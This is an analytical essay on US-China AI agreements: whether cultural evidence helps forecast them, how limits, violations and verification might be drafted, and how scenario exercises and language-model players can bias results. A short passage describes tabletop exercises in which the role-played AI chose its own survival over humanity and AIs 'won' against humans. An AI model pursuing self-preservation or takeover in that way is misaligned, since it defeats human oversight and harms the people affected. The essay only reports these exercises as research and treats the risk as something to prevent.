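Culture also changes too slowly to explain recent shifts in US-China relations. Trump escalated a trade war with China in 2025 and was warm to Xi in Washington in September 2026, as ABC News reported. Habits of fairness and trust in the two countries barely changed between those years. If relations can change this much while culture stays the same, cultural evidence is little help in forecasting relations in 2028.

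A larger likelihood ratio would need evidence closer to what we are forecasting. One example would be a finding that Chinese and American officials differ as much as students do when they play the same games. Researchers could also use game results to predict, before looking at the outcomes, which of many past negotiations had failed, and compare pairs of states with similar power and interests. A ratio of 3 would be justified if some cultural pattern were three times as common among pairs that reached an agreement as among pairs that didn't.

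Ordinary diplomatic news can easily be stronger evidence than cultural differences. Suppose that 80 percent of governments on their way to an agreement hold a scheduled round of talks on time, and that 60 percent of other governments do. News that the November dialogue took place would then raise a 30 percent forecast to 36 percent, and news that it didn't would lower the forecast to 18 percent. These percentages are guesses too, but historians could check them against records of past negotiations.

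### Common errors

One error is to treat a country's average result in a game as its character. This would have led a forecaster who read *Cooperation and Culture* in 1998 to conclude that the Chinese were the more cooperative side, and one who read the Chapman and Wuhan results in 2022 to conclude the opposite. Neither study justified a conclusion about how governments behave.

People tend to apply cultural explanations only to the other side. An American forecaster may ask how Chinese culture will affect an agreement while assuming that Americans simply respond to incentives. But the evidence covers both countries, and an American negotiator's habit of expecting direct answers is as cultural as a Chinese negotiator's concern for face.

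A forecaster can also easily count the same thing twice. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the odds by 0.8 because China's political system makes cheating hard to expose, and then by 0.8 again because of evidence that people there trust strangers less. Together, these adjustments lower the forecast from 30 to about 22 percent. But weak institutions may contribute to low trust, in which case the second adjustment partly repeats the first. The institutional and historical measures in the 125-country study overlapped in the same way.

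A forecaster can also count culture twice by adjusting a starting forecast that already reflects it. If the forecaster arrived at 30 percent by looking at how often Washington and Beijing have reached agreements in the past, that record already includes any effect of their cultures, so the ratio used to adjust for culture should be very close to 1. An adjustment is easier to justify when the starting figure is based on rival powers in general, because many of those pairs had a smaller or larger cultural gap than the United States and China.

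Cultural evidence goes out of date. Wuhan students' opinion of the United States fell noticeably in just over a year, and the largest comparison of how people treat foreigners dates from 2018. A forecast for 2028 should give less weight to an attitude measured once than to one that has held steady over several surveys.

### Could culture matter more than this?

Some scholars would think these adjustments far too small. Colin Gray, for example, regards culture as part of everything a state does, so he would reject treating it as one small item of evidence. A more moderate argument is that, by the threshold formula, a small difference in trust can decide whether both sides in an assurance game cooperate or both race. Laboratory games are also crude measures, which tend to make real relationships look weaker than they are.

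Both points are sound, and culture may well have a larger effect than the experiments show. But a forecaster also needs to know whether that effect makes an agreement more or less likely. Suppose culture either halves or doubles the odds of an agreement, and we have no idea which. A forecast of 30 percent would become either 18 or 46 percent, and the average of those is 32 percent, close to the original. A large effect in an unknown direction should make us less sure of our forecast, but it gives us little reason to raise or lower it.

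History doesn't suggest that a cultural gap is decisive either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987 despite great differences in ideology and political tradition. Britain and Germany had more in common before 1914 but failed to agree on naval limits. A few chosen cases can't rule out a substantial effect, but they make it hard to argue that culture usually determines the outcome.

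The strongest case for considering culture concerns how governments interpret each other in a crisis. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack. An official with an hour to decide may well fall back on assumptions about how the other side behaves, and some of those assumptions are cultural. This affects whether an agreement survives its first emergency more than whether anyone signs it. Cultural knowledge may therefore be more useful to negotiators than to forecasters. Knowing how Chinese officials are likely to react to a sudden inspection request can help an American negotiator word it, even if that knowledge hardly changes the odds of a treaty.

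## What does the evidence suggest for the terms of an AI agreement?

Cooperation games are more useful for choosing the terms of an AI agreement than for forecasting one. A drafter needs to know only that the two sides may disagree about what is fair or what counts as cheating, and can then choose terms that each can accept for its own reasons. This approach favours equal rules of conduct, definitions based on things both sides can observe, a joint inquiry before anyone retaliates, a cap on retaliation, and commitments that grow in steps. Nobody has tested these terms on an AI agreement, so the case for them comes from laboratory games and older treaties.

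### How should the limits be divided?

Suppose country A has 100 units of computing power for training AI and country B has 40. Negotiators are considering three proposals:

| Proposal | A may use | B may use | B's limit as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Equal limits | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Both cut by 20 percent | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| A freezes and B may catch up partway | 100 | 70 | 70% |

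An official from A could sincerely call the 20 percent cut generous, because A would give up 20 units and B only 8. An official from B would object that the cut would keep B permanently behind A. Equal limits would seem natural to B, but A would have to give up 40 units while B gained room to grow. Each proposal follows a reasonable principle, so a government that refuses one isn't necessarily bargaining in bad faith.

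The fairness studies suggest that people will ask how the leading country got ahead. In the 60-country study, people almost everywhere cared about what caused an inequality, and most people in China accepted gains from luck. That doesn't mean Chinese negotiators would accept an American lead, partly because the two sides disagree on the facts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a US official's view that Chinese models have narrowed the gap mainly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Even if they share a view of merit, someone who believes the first account will think equal limits reward cheating, while someone who believes the second will think China earned its position.

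A generous offer can also raise suspicion. Some New Guinea villagers refused offers of more than half the money, perhaps because a large gift would have put them in debt. Governments have a more practical reason to be suspicious, because a government that volunteers for a low limit on computing power may have found a way to train models with less. A proposer should therefore explain what it gains from its offer.

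Past arms agreements suggest that governments find equal final limits easier to defend at home than ratios. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States, Britain and Japan keep battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice to leave in 1934, though the limits also obstructed its plans to expand in Asia. In 1972 the United States accepted 1,054 land-based missile launchers against about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, a gap partly offset by the American lead in warheads and bombers. The Senate still asked that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union, and the next treaty, signed in 1979, set equal overall ceilings. In 1987 the two sides agreed to an equal limit of zero on intermediate-range missiles, although the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 and the United States 846.

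These cases are few, but they include countries with quite different cultures. The safest starting point is a rule of conduct that applies equally to both sides, such as testing advanced models before release, because they can accept it without agreeing on who deserves to be ahead. If an agreement needs numerical limits, an allowance for late starters is easier to accept with an end date. For example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

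Another option is for one side to write two packages it likes equally and let the other choose, much as one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. This way, the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair. The experiments give good reason to expect disagreement about fairness, but only weak evidence about which principle a particular government will prefer.

### What counts as a violation?

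The dispute over distillation shows how hard it can be to define cheating. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but call these campaigns malicious, in part because the companies broke the American developers' terms of use. They also say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

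US officials had already raised the issue in Chengdu in July, warning that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. So the two governments seem to agree that distillation is sometimes acceptable and theft is not. They disagree about which cases are theft, and the answer depends on the test. Here are four invented cases:

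| Case | Breaks the developer's terms? | Very large volume? | Hides who is asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university openly uses 10,000 answers, against the terms | Yes | No | No |
| A company uses false names to collect billions of words, against the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company collects as much with permission | No | Yes | No |
| A company uses a false name to collect 10,000 answers, and the terms allow it | No | No | Yes |

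Only the second case fails all three tests. Negotiators could prohibit that kind of case first and argue about the others later. Using the developer's terms alone would let American companies decide what Beijing must prohibit, since they can rewrite their terms at any time. A volume limit would be easier to measure, but it would also catch companies that had permission.

Interests explain this dispute at least as well as culture does. Chinese developers currently have more to learn from American models than American developers have to learn from Chinese ones, and US export controls limit the chips they can buy. American AI companies have defended training on copyrighted books and articles without permission. If Chinese models pulled well ahead, the two governments might swap arguments.

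Cooperation games offer little guidance on how to define a violation, because the experimenter decides what counts as a contribution and every player sees the same numbers. We can only infer that a government that thinks it has broken no rule will see a penalty as an attack. Drafters can reduce this risk by attaching a list of cases that both sides consider violations and a list of cases that both consider acceptable. It matters little if the two sides have different reasons, as long as they agree on the cases.

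### Who should respond to a violation?

The injured government could retaliate directly, or a joint body or outside panel could investigate first. The closest experiments compare punishment by other players with punishment by a central authority. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, pooled 187 results from 76 papers. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average and rewards raised it by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no difference between central punishment and punishment by other players, although they had predicted that central punishment would work less well because people suspect the powerful of serving themselves.

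A treaty body might still work less well than these results suggest. The "authority" was mostly a fine imposed by the experimenter, who had no stake in the game and whom nobody could ignore. The experiments with central punishment also differed from the others in many respects. Three pairs of experiments allow a closer comparison:

| Experiments | Effect of punishment by other players | Effect of central punishment |
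|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2007 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Britain, 2008 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Britain, 2010 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Central punishment did better in Japan and worse in Britain. This difference may have nothing to do with culture, because the central punisher had to pay to punish in Britain but not in Japan. The samples were also small.

The most useful evidence would show whether a central authority helps in places where people often punish contributors. In the 16-city study, letting players punish each other raised contributions by 1.36 standard deviations in Boston and 1.23 in Chengdu, but had no effect in Athens or Muscat. Balliet and colleagues list no experiment with central punishment in Greece, Oman or any other place where punishment by players had failed. Nearly all the experiments with central punishment took place in the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan.

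How people choose the authority seems to matter too. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman had Ugandan farmers play a public goods game with one person in charge of punishment. Farmers contributed more when they had elected that person than when that person was chosen by lottery. By analogy, governments may respond better to a body whose members they helped choose, though a government has far more power than a farmer to ignore a ruling it dislikes.

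Direct retaliation between two rivals can escalate when each side overestimates the harm done to it. Suppose each side retaliates in kind but feels the harm it suffers as 20 percent greater than the other side intended. An initial injury of 1 brings a response of 1.2, then 1.44, and after ten responses the harm has grown to about 6.2. Evidence from games is mixed. Nikos Nikiforakis found in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008) that cooperation broke down when players could punish those who had punished them, while Fu and colleagues found that an extra stage of punishment did no harm. In either case, a cap on retaliation is a precaution with little downside.

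The World Trade Organization lets a member that wins a case retaliate only up to the value of the harm, and arbitrators settle the amount if the two sides disagree. In a 1999 dispute over bananas, the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. Harm from a secret AI project would be much harder to value in money, so an AI agreement might need to list permitted responses instead, such as suspending data sharing for six months.

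A government can disable a tribunal by blocking appointments to it, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government can now appeal and leave the case unresolved. Drafters of an AI agreement can guard against this with a default rule, for example one that lets the injured side use a response listed in the agreement if the panel hasn't reported within 60 days.

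A joint body can help resolve suspected violations without the power to issue rulings. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972, met privately to discuss suspected violations of their missile treaties. The Americans asked about new Soviet silos, were told that they were for launch control, and later concluded that this was true. The Soviets complained about covers over American silos, and the Americans changed the covers. In 1978 the commission also clarified what counted as testing a missile defence system. The commission was much less useful against deliberate cheating. American satellites found a prohibited radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviets insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft and didn't admit the violation until 1989.

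Responding in steps helps when monitoring is error-prone. If each side has a 5 percent chance every quarter of wrongly appearing to cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 87 percent. An agreement that collapses at the first alarm will therefore probably collapse even if both sides are honest. If retaliation requires two alarms in a row about the same country, the chance of mistaken retaliation falls to about 9 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent. A harmless building that looks suspicious one quarter will still look suspicious the next, and only an inspection would help.

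Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested a game with random errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Players often did well by overlooking a first defection and returning to cooperation after retaliating. A treaty could similarly begin with a private question, followed by an inspection and then a capped response. Asking privately first would suit officials concerned about face, though the Americans and Soviets also found privacy useful. The whole sequence has to be quicker than the violation it is meant to stop, so a year of consultations would be too slow to stop a secret training run that takes three months.

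### Does the wording have to match?

The American and Chinese accounts of the September 2026 summit are an unusually clear example of two governments describing the same understanding differently. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American fact sheet, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version:

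| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

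The different dates could matter a little, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one. The different names could matter more. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, but researchers normally use it for AI that far surpasses people. If a hospital's scheduling program failed and endangered patients, Chinese officials could consider the failure an "AI incident", while a later American administration could decide that a simple program was not "SI" and needed no report.

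The two accounts also emphasise different things. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the White House mentioned coal purchases and American concerns about the supply of rare earths, minerals used in electronics. Neither appears among the eight Chinese items. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that in May, too, the White House named rare earths and China's main account did not. It also argues that the two sides defined "strategic stability", a phrase they used again in September, differently. Each government was probably writing for its own audience, so the differences are poor evidence of a cultural misunderstanding.

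Ambiguous wording can help governments reach an agreement. In the English text that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses a word that can also mean "recognises". The two governments have argued about the wording ever since, but insisting on a single meaning might have prevented the agreement.

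Ambiguity is most dangerous in clauses that specify when officials should act, and least harmful in titles and preambles, which nobody has to carry out. For example, if two governments haven't agreed on what counts as an incident, one might take the other's silence for concealment when the other thought there was nothing to report.

Drafters can avoid the argument over names by referring to "covered systems" and listing them, for instance as models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Cross-cultural researchers often have a second translator turn their instructions back into the original language, to check that participants everywhere are playing the same game. Treaty drafters could do the same with every clause that requires action. This is one of the safer inferences from the experiments because it relies on how researchers worded their instructions rather than on how students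 responded.

### How can each side check on the other?

Researchers have proposed ways to verify limits on AI training without giving inspectors full access to a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. They would also need to know where the chips were, because a developer could otherwise train on hidden chips.

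*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the devices don't exist yet or need more testing. Using several methods would give some protection if one failed. Norms and institutions probably matter most for the methods that rely on people. For example, an engineer's willingness to report their own government to foreigners depends on their loyalties and on what would happen to them afterwards. Monitoring devices depend less on norms and institutions, but each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

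Governments could start with a modest exchange of technical practices, which would be easier than negotiating arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that talks between the two countries stay limited to such an exchange, covering cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability but not export controls. It also recommends that the delegations include technical experts alongside senior officials. These talks would not enable either side to catch cheating, but they could show each side whether the other keeps small promises.

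Larger promises can also proceed in steps. Suppose each country agrees to open ten data centres to inspectors. Opening one costs its owner 1 point in lost secrecy and is worth 3 points to the other country. If they open all ten at once and one country cheats, the honest one loses 10 points. If they open one a month and stop as soon as either cheats, the honest country loses only 1. The temptation changes over time:

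| Month | What a cheater saves that month | Future gains it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

A country that cheats before the last month loses far more than it gains, but in the last month it has nothing left to lose. If both countries expect the other to cheat in month 10, they have less reason to cooperate in month 9, and cooperation can fail in the earlier months too. A drafter can avoid this by setting no end date for the exchanges. Steps also work if one country is more trusting than the other, because neither has to risk much at once. However, they protect only against broken promises that the other side can see, so a country could open ten ordinary data centres to inspectors while doing the dangerous work in an eleventh.

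### What if many countries take part?

A worldwide agreement could require every country to ratify before it takes effect, or enter into force once enough have done so. Suppose ten countries decide independently, and each has the same chance of ratifying:

| Chance that each country ratifies | All ten ratify | At least seven ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 80% | 11% | 88% |
| 70% | 3% | 65% |

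Real governments watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. But requiring every government to ratify still gives each one a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect in less than 18 months.

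A threshold also protects early joiners, who have no obligations until enough others sign. Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes, in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (1999), found that similar protection increased cooperation in the laboratory, where people contributed more toward a group target if they would get their money back when the group fell short. Such protection should help most where countries are willing to cooperate but expect little from each other, whatever their culture.

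It may also help to start an agreement with a few countries and add others gradually. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) used a group version of the assurance game, in which everyone's earnings depend on the member who makes the least effort. Groups that started with twelve people coordinated badly, but groups that started with two and grew slowly often did better, as long as newcomers could see how the earlier members had behaved. However, countries left out of an agreement at the start may object to rules they had no part in writing.

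For AI, a threshold based on the number of countries would work poorly, because most countries don't train advanced models. A threshold of 80 percent of the world's AI computing power would make more sense, but it would give a veto to any country with more than 20 percent, including the United States. According to Stan, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards" in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A two-country agreement that others could join later would avoid a choice between these positions.

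### Don't interests and verification decide everything?

A sceptic might argue that two governments will manage with imperfect wording if they want an agreement and can check on each other, and that no wording will help them otherwise. The sceptic is right when secret cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because the governments then face a prisoner's dilemma, and neither private consultations nor careful translation would give them much reason to comply. Better drafting is also unlikely to change the United States' refusal to accept global rules.

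The objection is weaker when several agreements would leave both sides better off. In the example with countries A and B, both might prefer any limit for B between 45 and 70 units to no agreement. Their interests restrict the limit to that range but don't determine the exact figure. Ideas of fairness can help them agree on a figure, or lead them to reject one that would have benefited both.

Verification doesn't settle every argument. Satellites showed that the Soviets had built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but Washington and Moscow still disputed its purpose for six years. Moscow admitted the violation when it wanted better relations with Washington, so a sceptic can fairly attribute the admission to a change of interests. Even so, a shared definition and a deadline for answering would have made it harder to stall for so long.

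These terms cost little compared with inspections, so negotiators rarely have to choose between them. If they do, inspection rights should come first, because a government can correct a misunderstanding about wording later but may not be able to recover from a secret project it could not detect.

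## Do scenario exercises mislead when all the players share a culture?

An AI scenario exercise in which Americans play the Chinese government probably gives a poor idea of what that government would do, but nobody knows how poor. There seems to be no published AI exercise in which Chinese and American teams played against each other, and no controlled test of whether the players' nationality changes the outcome. The evidence for a bias is indirect and comes from cooperation games, a few wargame experiments and the way organisers run the exercises.

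The forecast *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

### How the exercises work

In a scenario exercise, people play the roles of governments or companies in an invented crisis. Organisers write the opening situation and assign the parts. Each turn, the teams choose their moves and a referee decides the outcome. Afterwards, everyone discusses what they did and why.

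Intelligence Rising is a board game about a race to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it typically has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI, and it takes four to five hours. In each turn, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows how advances depend on one another. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then works out the results, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

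Three senior facilitators reviewed 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. International agreements emerged repeatedly, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. The facilitators concluded that cooperation between countries is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. That conclusion is their judgement after watching almost 200 hours of play, not a measurement, and they designed the game mainly for teaching.

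The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a faster exercise. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with a dozen people, including one playing the US president, one playing a chief of staff and one representing the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which led it to choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

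One person who played two of the project's variants reported very different endings. In "Plan A", an alarmed and competent US government led an agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, but the AIs won easily. China had too little computing power and influence to get its proposal accepted, and even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it.

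The project's latest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depicts the United States and China striking a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. That result depends on the assumption that China would have reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, because the United States would probably win the race if there were no deal. But responders in the ultimatum game often refuse a small share, and a real Chinese government might also refuse terms that someone playing its role would accept.

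Nobody plays China in the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president, in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part.

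RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that, in a scenario where rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A second *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the "Two Moonshots" scenario, in which players learn about China's AI programme from a written briefing. This format suits a study of how American officials reach a decision, but it can't show how Beijing would respond to an accusation, because nobody in the exercise answers for China.

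### Who plays China?

American organisers have represented China in several ways. CSIS ran an exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress and their staff faced simulated Chinese cyberattacks, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game at George Mason University in which the institute's staff played China. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Hoover Institution wargame in which Washington staffers and specialists in China policy played the Chinese generals.

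The largest of these exercises, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), used a script. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised a US president about a naval crisis near Taiwan. Each team was randomly assigned to face a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

| Exercise | Who acted for China |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A team of participants |
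| AI Futures Project | A participant |
| RAND's "Day After AGI" | Nobody |
| National Security Institute | The organisers' own staff |
| Hoover Institution wargame | Washington staffers and China policy specialists |
| Lamparth and colleagues | A script with two versions |

Americans and Chinese people do discuss AI risks with each other outside government. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China in spring 2026 to talk about how people might lose control of AI. But people in a discussion can agree on a principle without having to apply it, whereas in an exercise they have to choose while the other side waits.

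### How a shared culture could bias the result

The best-known risk is mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side reasons and values things as one's own side does. In May 2026 Semafor reported two analysts' view that American officials wrongly assume that a high-level meeting with Beijing signals a concession. If an American official who believed this played China and agreed to a summit in the game, they might feel obliged to concede something. Everyone else at the table would probably find this natural, so nobody would notice the mistake in the debriefing.

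Players can also make the opposite mistake and turn the absent side into a caricature. The scenario itself may encourage this. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most American designers start a war game over Taiwan with a Chinese attack on American forces, because it is otherwise hard to get the two countries to fight. Players who have seen China strike first in several exercises may come to expect it.

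Players can portray China as too similar to the United States (mirror-imaging) or too different from it (caricature), so an organiser who suspects a bias can't simply adjust the result in one direction.

Trust between the players is another source of error. In the assurance game from the forecasting example, each side needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate. Suppose the players are 80 percent confident in each other, but the real governments would be only 50 percent confident. The players will keep their agreement and the governments will race, even if the players understood both governments' interests perfectly. Exercises like this probably overstate cooperation, because people who work in the same field and will meet again next week have unusually good reasons to trust each other.

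Referees can share the players' assumptions or protect those of the organisers. In the US military's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The referees refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do, partly because thousands of people still had training to complete. As a result, the exercise gave little idea of what an inventive enemy could achieve.

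Players who all share a nationality can still predict an adversary's behavior correctly. In September 1964, Americans played North Vietnam in a Pentagon game called Sigma II, which suggested that bombing would not make Hanoi give up. The Johnson administration began sustained bombing the following year, and Hanoi kept fighting. The example shows that people can sometimes work out how an unfamiliar adversary will act, though one success doesn't show that such games are usually accurate.

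### Ignorance about China is a different problem

A player may misjudge China because they share American assumptions or because they don't know the facts. An engineer from Shanghai might know less about how China's leaders make decisions than an American who has studied them for 20 years.

*Occidental Fall*, by Czin and Matthias, is a good example of what a specialist can add. They reviewed Chinese speeches, newspapers and journals and found a broad consensus that the United States is in decline. They also found that, at least until recently, this belief mostly had not made Beijing bolder, although some American analysts had predicted in 2021 that it would. Chinese officials seem to have concluded that time was on their side and that a declining but powerful country was dangerous to provoke.

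A player who had read only that Chinese leaders expect American decline would probably play China too aggressively. A page of briefing could correct that, but it would be less likely to change what the player found insulting or how long they would wait before retaliating. A simple way to distinguish the two problems would be to brief half the groups thoroughly and see which of their errors remain.

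Semafor also reported that Washington is running low on China specialists, partly because Americans fear that studying in China will hurt their careers. It described misunderstandings on the Chinese side too, where universities have replaced Western scholarly frameworks with nationalist ones. An exercise in Beijing with only Chinese players could go wrong in the same ways as one in Washington with only American players.

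### Does it matter who plays?

The composition of a team seems to matter. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, teams made two sets of decisions, and the first had no effect on the situation they faced in the second. Teams that chose aggressive actions the first time did so again 94 percent of the time. For teams that had chosen calming actions, the figure was 65 percent. So the teams differed in some lasting way, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference was in their professions, their politics or the personality of whoever spoke most.

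The same experiment shows why a mistaken portrayal of China could distort an exercise. The researchers varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, how well its crew was trained and how China behaved. Only China's behaviour significantly affected the experts' choices. If that is typical, whoever writes or plays China's part has a good deal of influence over the result.

Players' theories of world politics may also matter. After a student crisis game, the Schar Strategic Gaming Project reported that teams that followed realism made different assumptions about their adversaries than teams that followed liberalism, though this is based on the students' own account of their reasoning. In the ultimatum game with American policy elites, experienced officials also bargained somewhat differently from students.

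None of this compares nationalities. The tools for doing so exist, because researchers already run wargames as experiments, giving similar groups the same crisis with one thing changed:

- In an experiment that its designer described in War on the Rocks, some groups learned that an enemy had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a manned aircraft. The drone led to less escalation.
- CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from 2023 in which players with at least ten years' experience knew more or less about a rival's use of AI.
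- The Hoover Institution has repeated one crisis game with many teams of four to six players to study cyber operations and nuclear stability.

All of them varied the technology or what players knew about it. The closest controlled evidence on nationality comes from the negotiation experiments and the red-button game described earlier. Americans faced Chinese partners in those studies, but nobody acted for a government.

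### Can language models fill the empty seats?

Organisers who cannot recruit Chinese players could use a language model in their place. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes a platform on which people play open-ended wargames with or against AI personas. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, built the platform.

In an early comparison with human experts, Lamparth and colleagues gave their naval crisis to three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had each write out a discussion among six advisers. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the decisions. Models that insensitive to assigned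 roles would hardly have played a Chinese official differently from an American one.

Those models are now obsolete, and current ones probably follow a role much better, but they still have their own tendencies in economic games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that if GPT-4's partner defected once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. In the *GT-HarmBench* games, 15 leading models chose the socially beneficial action in 62 percent of cases. Human cooperation rates are often in that range, but a model can match the human average without reacting to offers and threats as people do.

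The language of a conversation and the country in the question both affect a model's answers. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang reported in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025) that GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE both put more emphasis on relationships and context in Chinese than in English. The same year, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. There are no results from Chinese officials to compare this with, so nobody can say whether the models make China too mild.

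*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) cites a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that when a country controls its press, models give answers more favourable to its government if people use that country's language. A model that plays China in Chinese may therefore resemble official media, and official language can be a poor guide to policy, as Johnston found with Ming officials.

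Results from crisis simulations depend heavily on the rules. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the simulations. The models chose from a 30-step ladder that runs from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A threat to attack with strategic nuclear weapons is rated 850 or 950 on this ladder, but it counts as only 350 in deciding who gains territory until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Players who want such a threat to count in full therefore have a reason to use a tactical weapon first, which may account for some of the 95 percent.

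League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In two versions, the models set their own aims and avoided war. In a third, one side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. Each version was run only a few times. The models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from an escalation ladder, so League and Dawson can't tell which change explains the difference from Payne's results. In the National Security Institute's December 2024 game, the AI team played defensively and the human team escalated.

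Running a model more often doesn't solve the problem. League and Dawson point out that a thousand runs of one model repeat the same bias. Models can also reproduce history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

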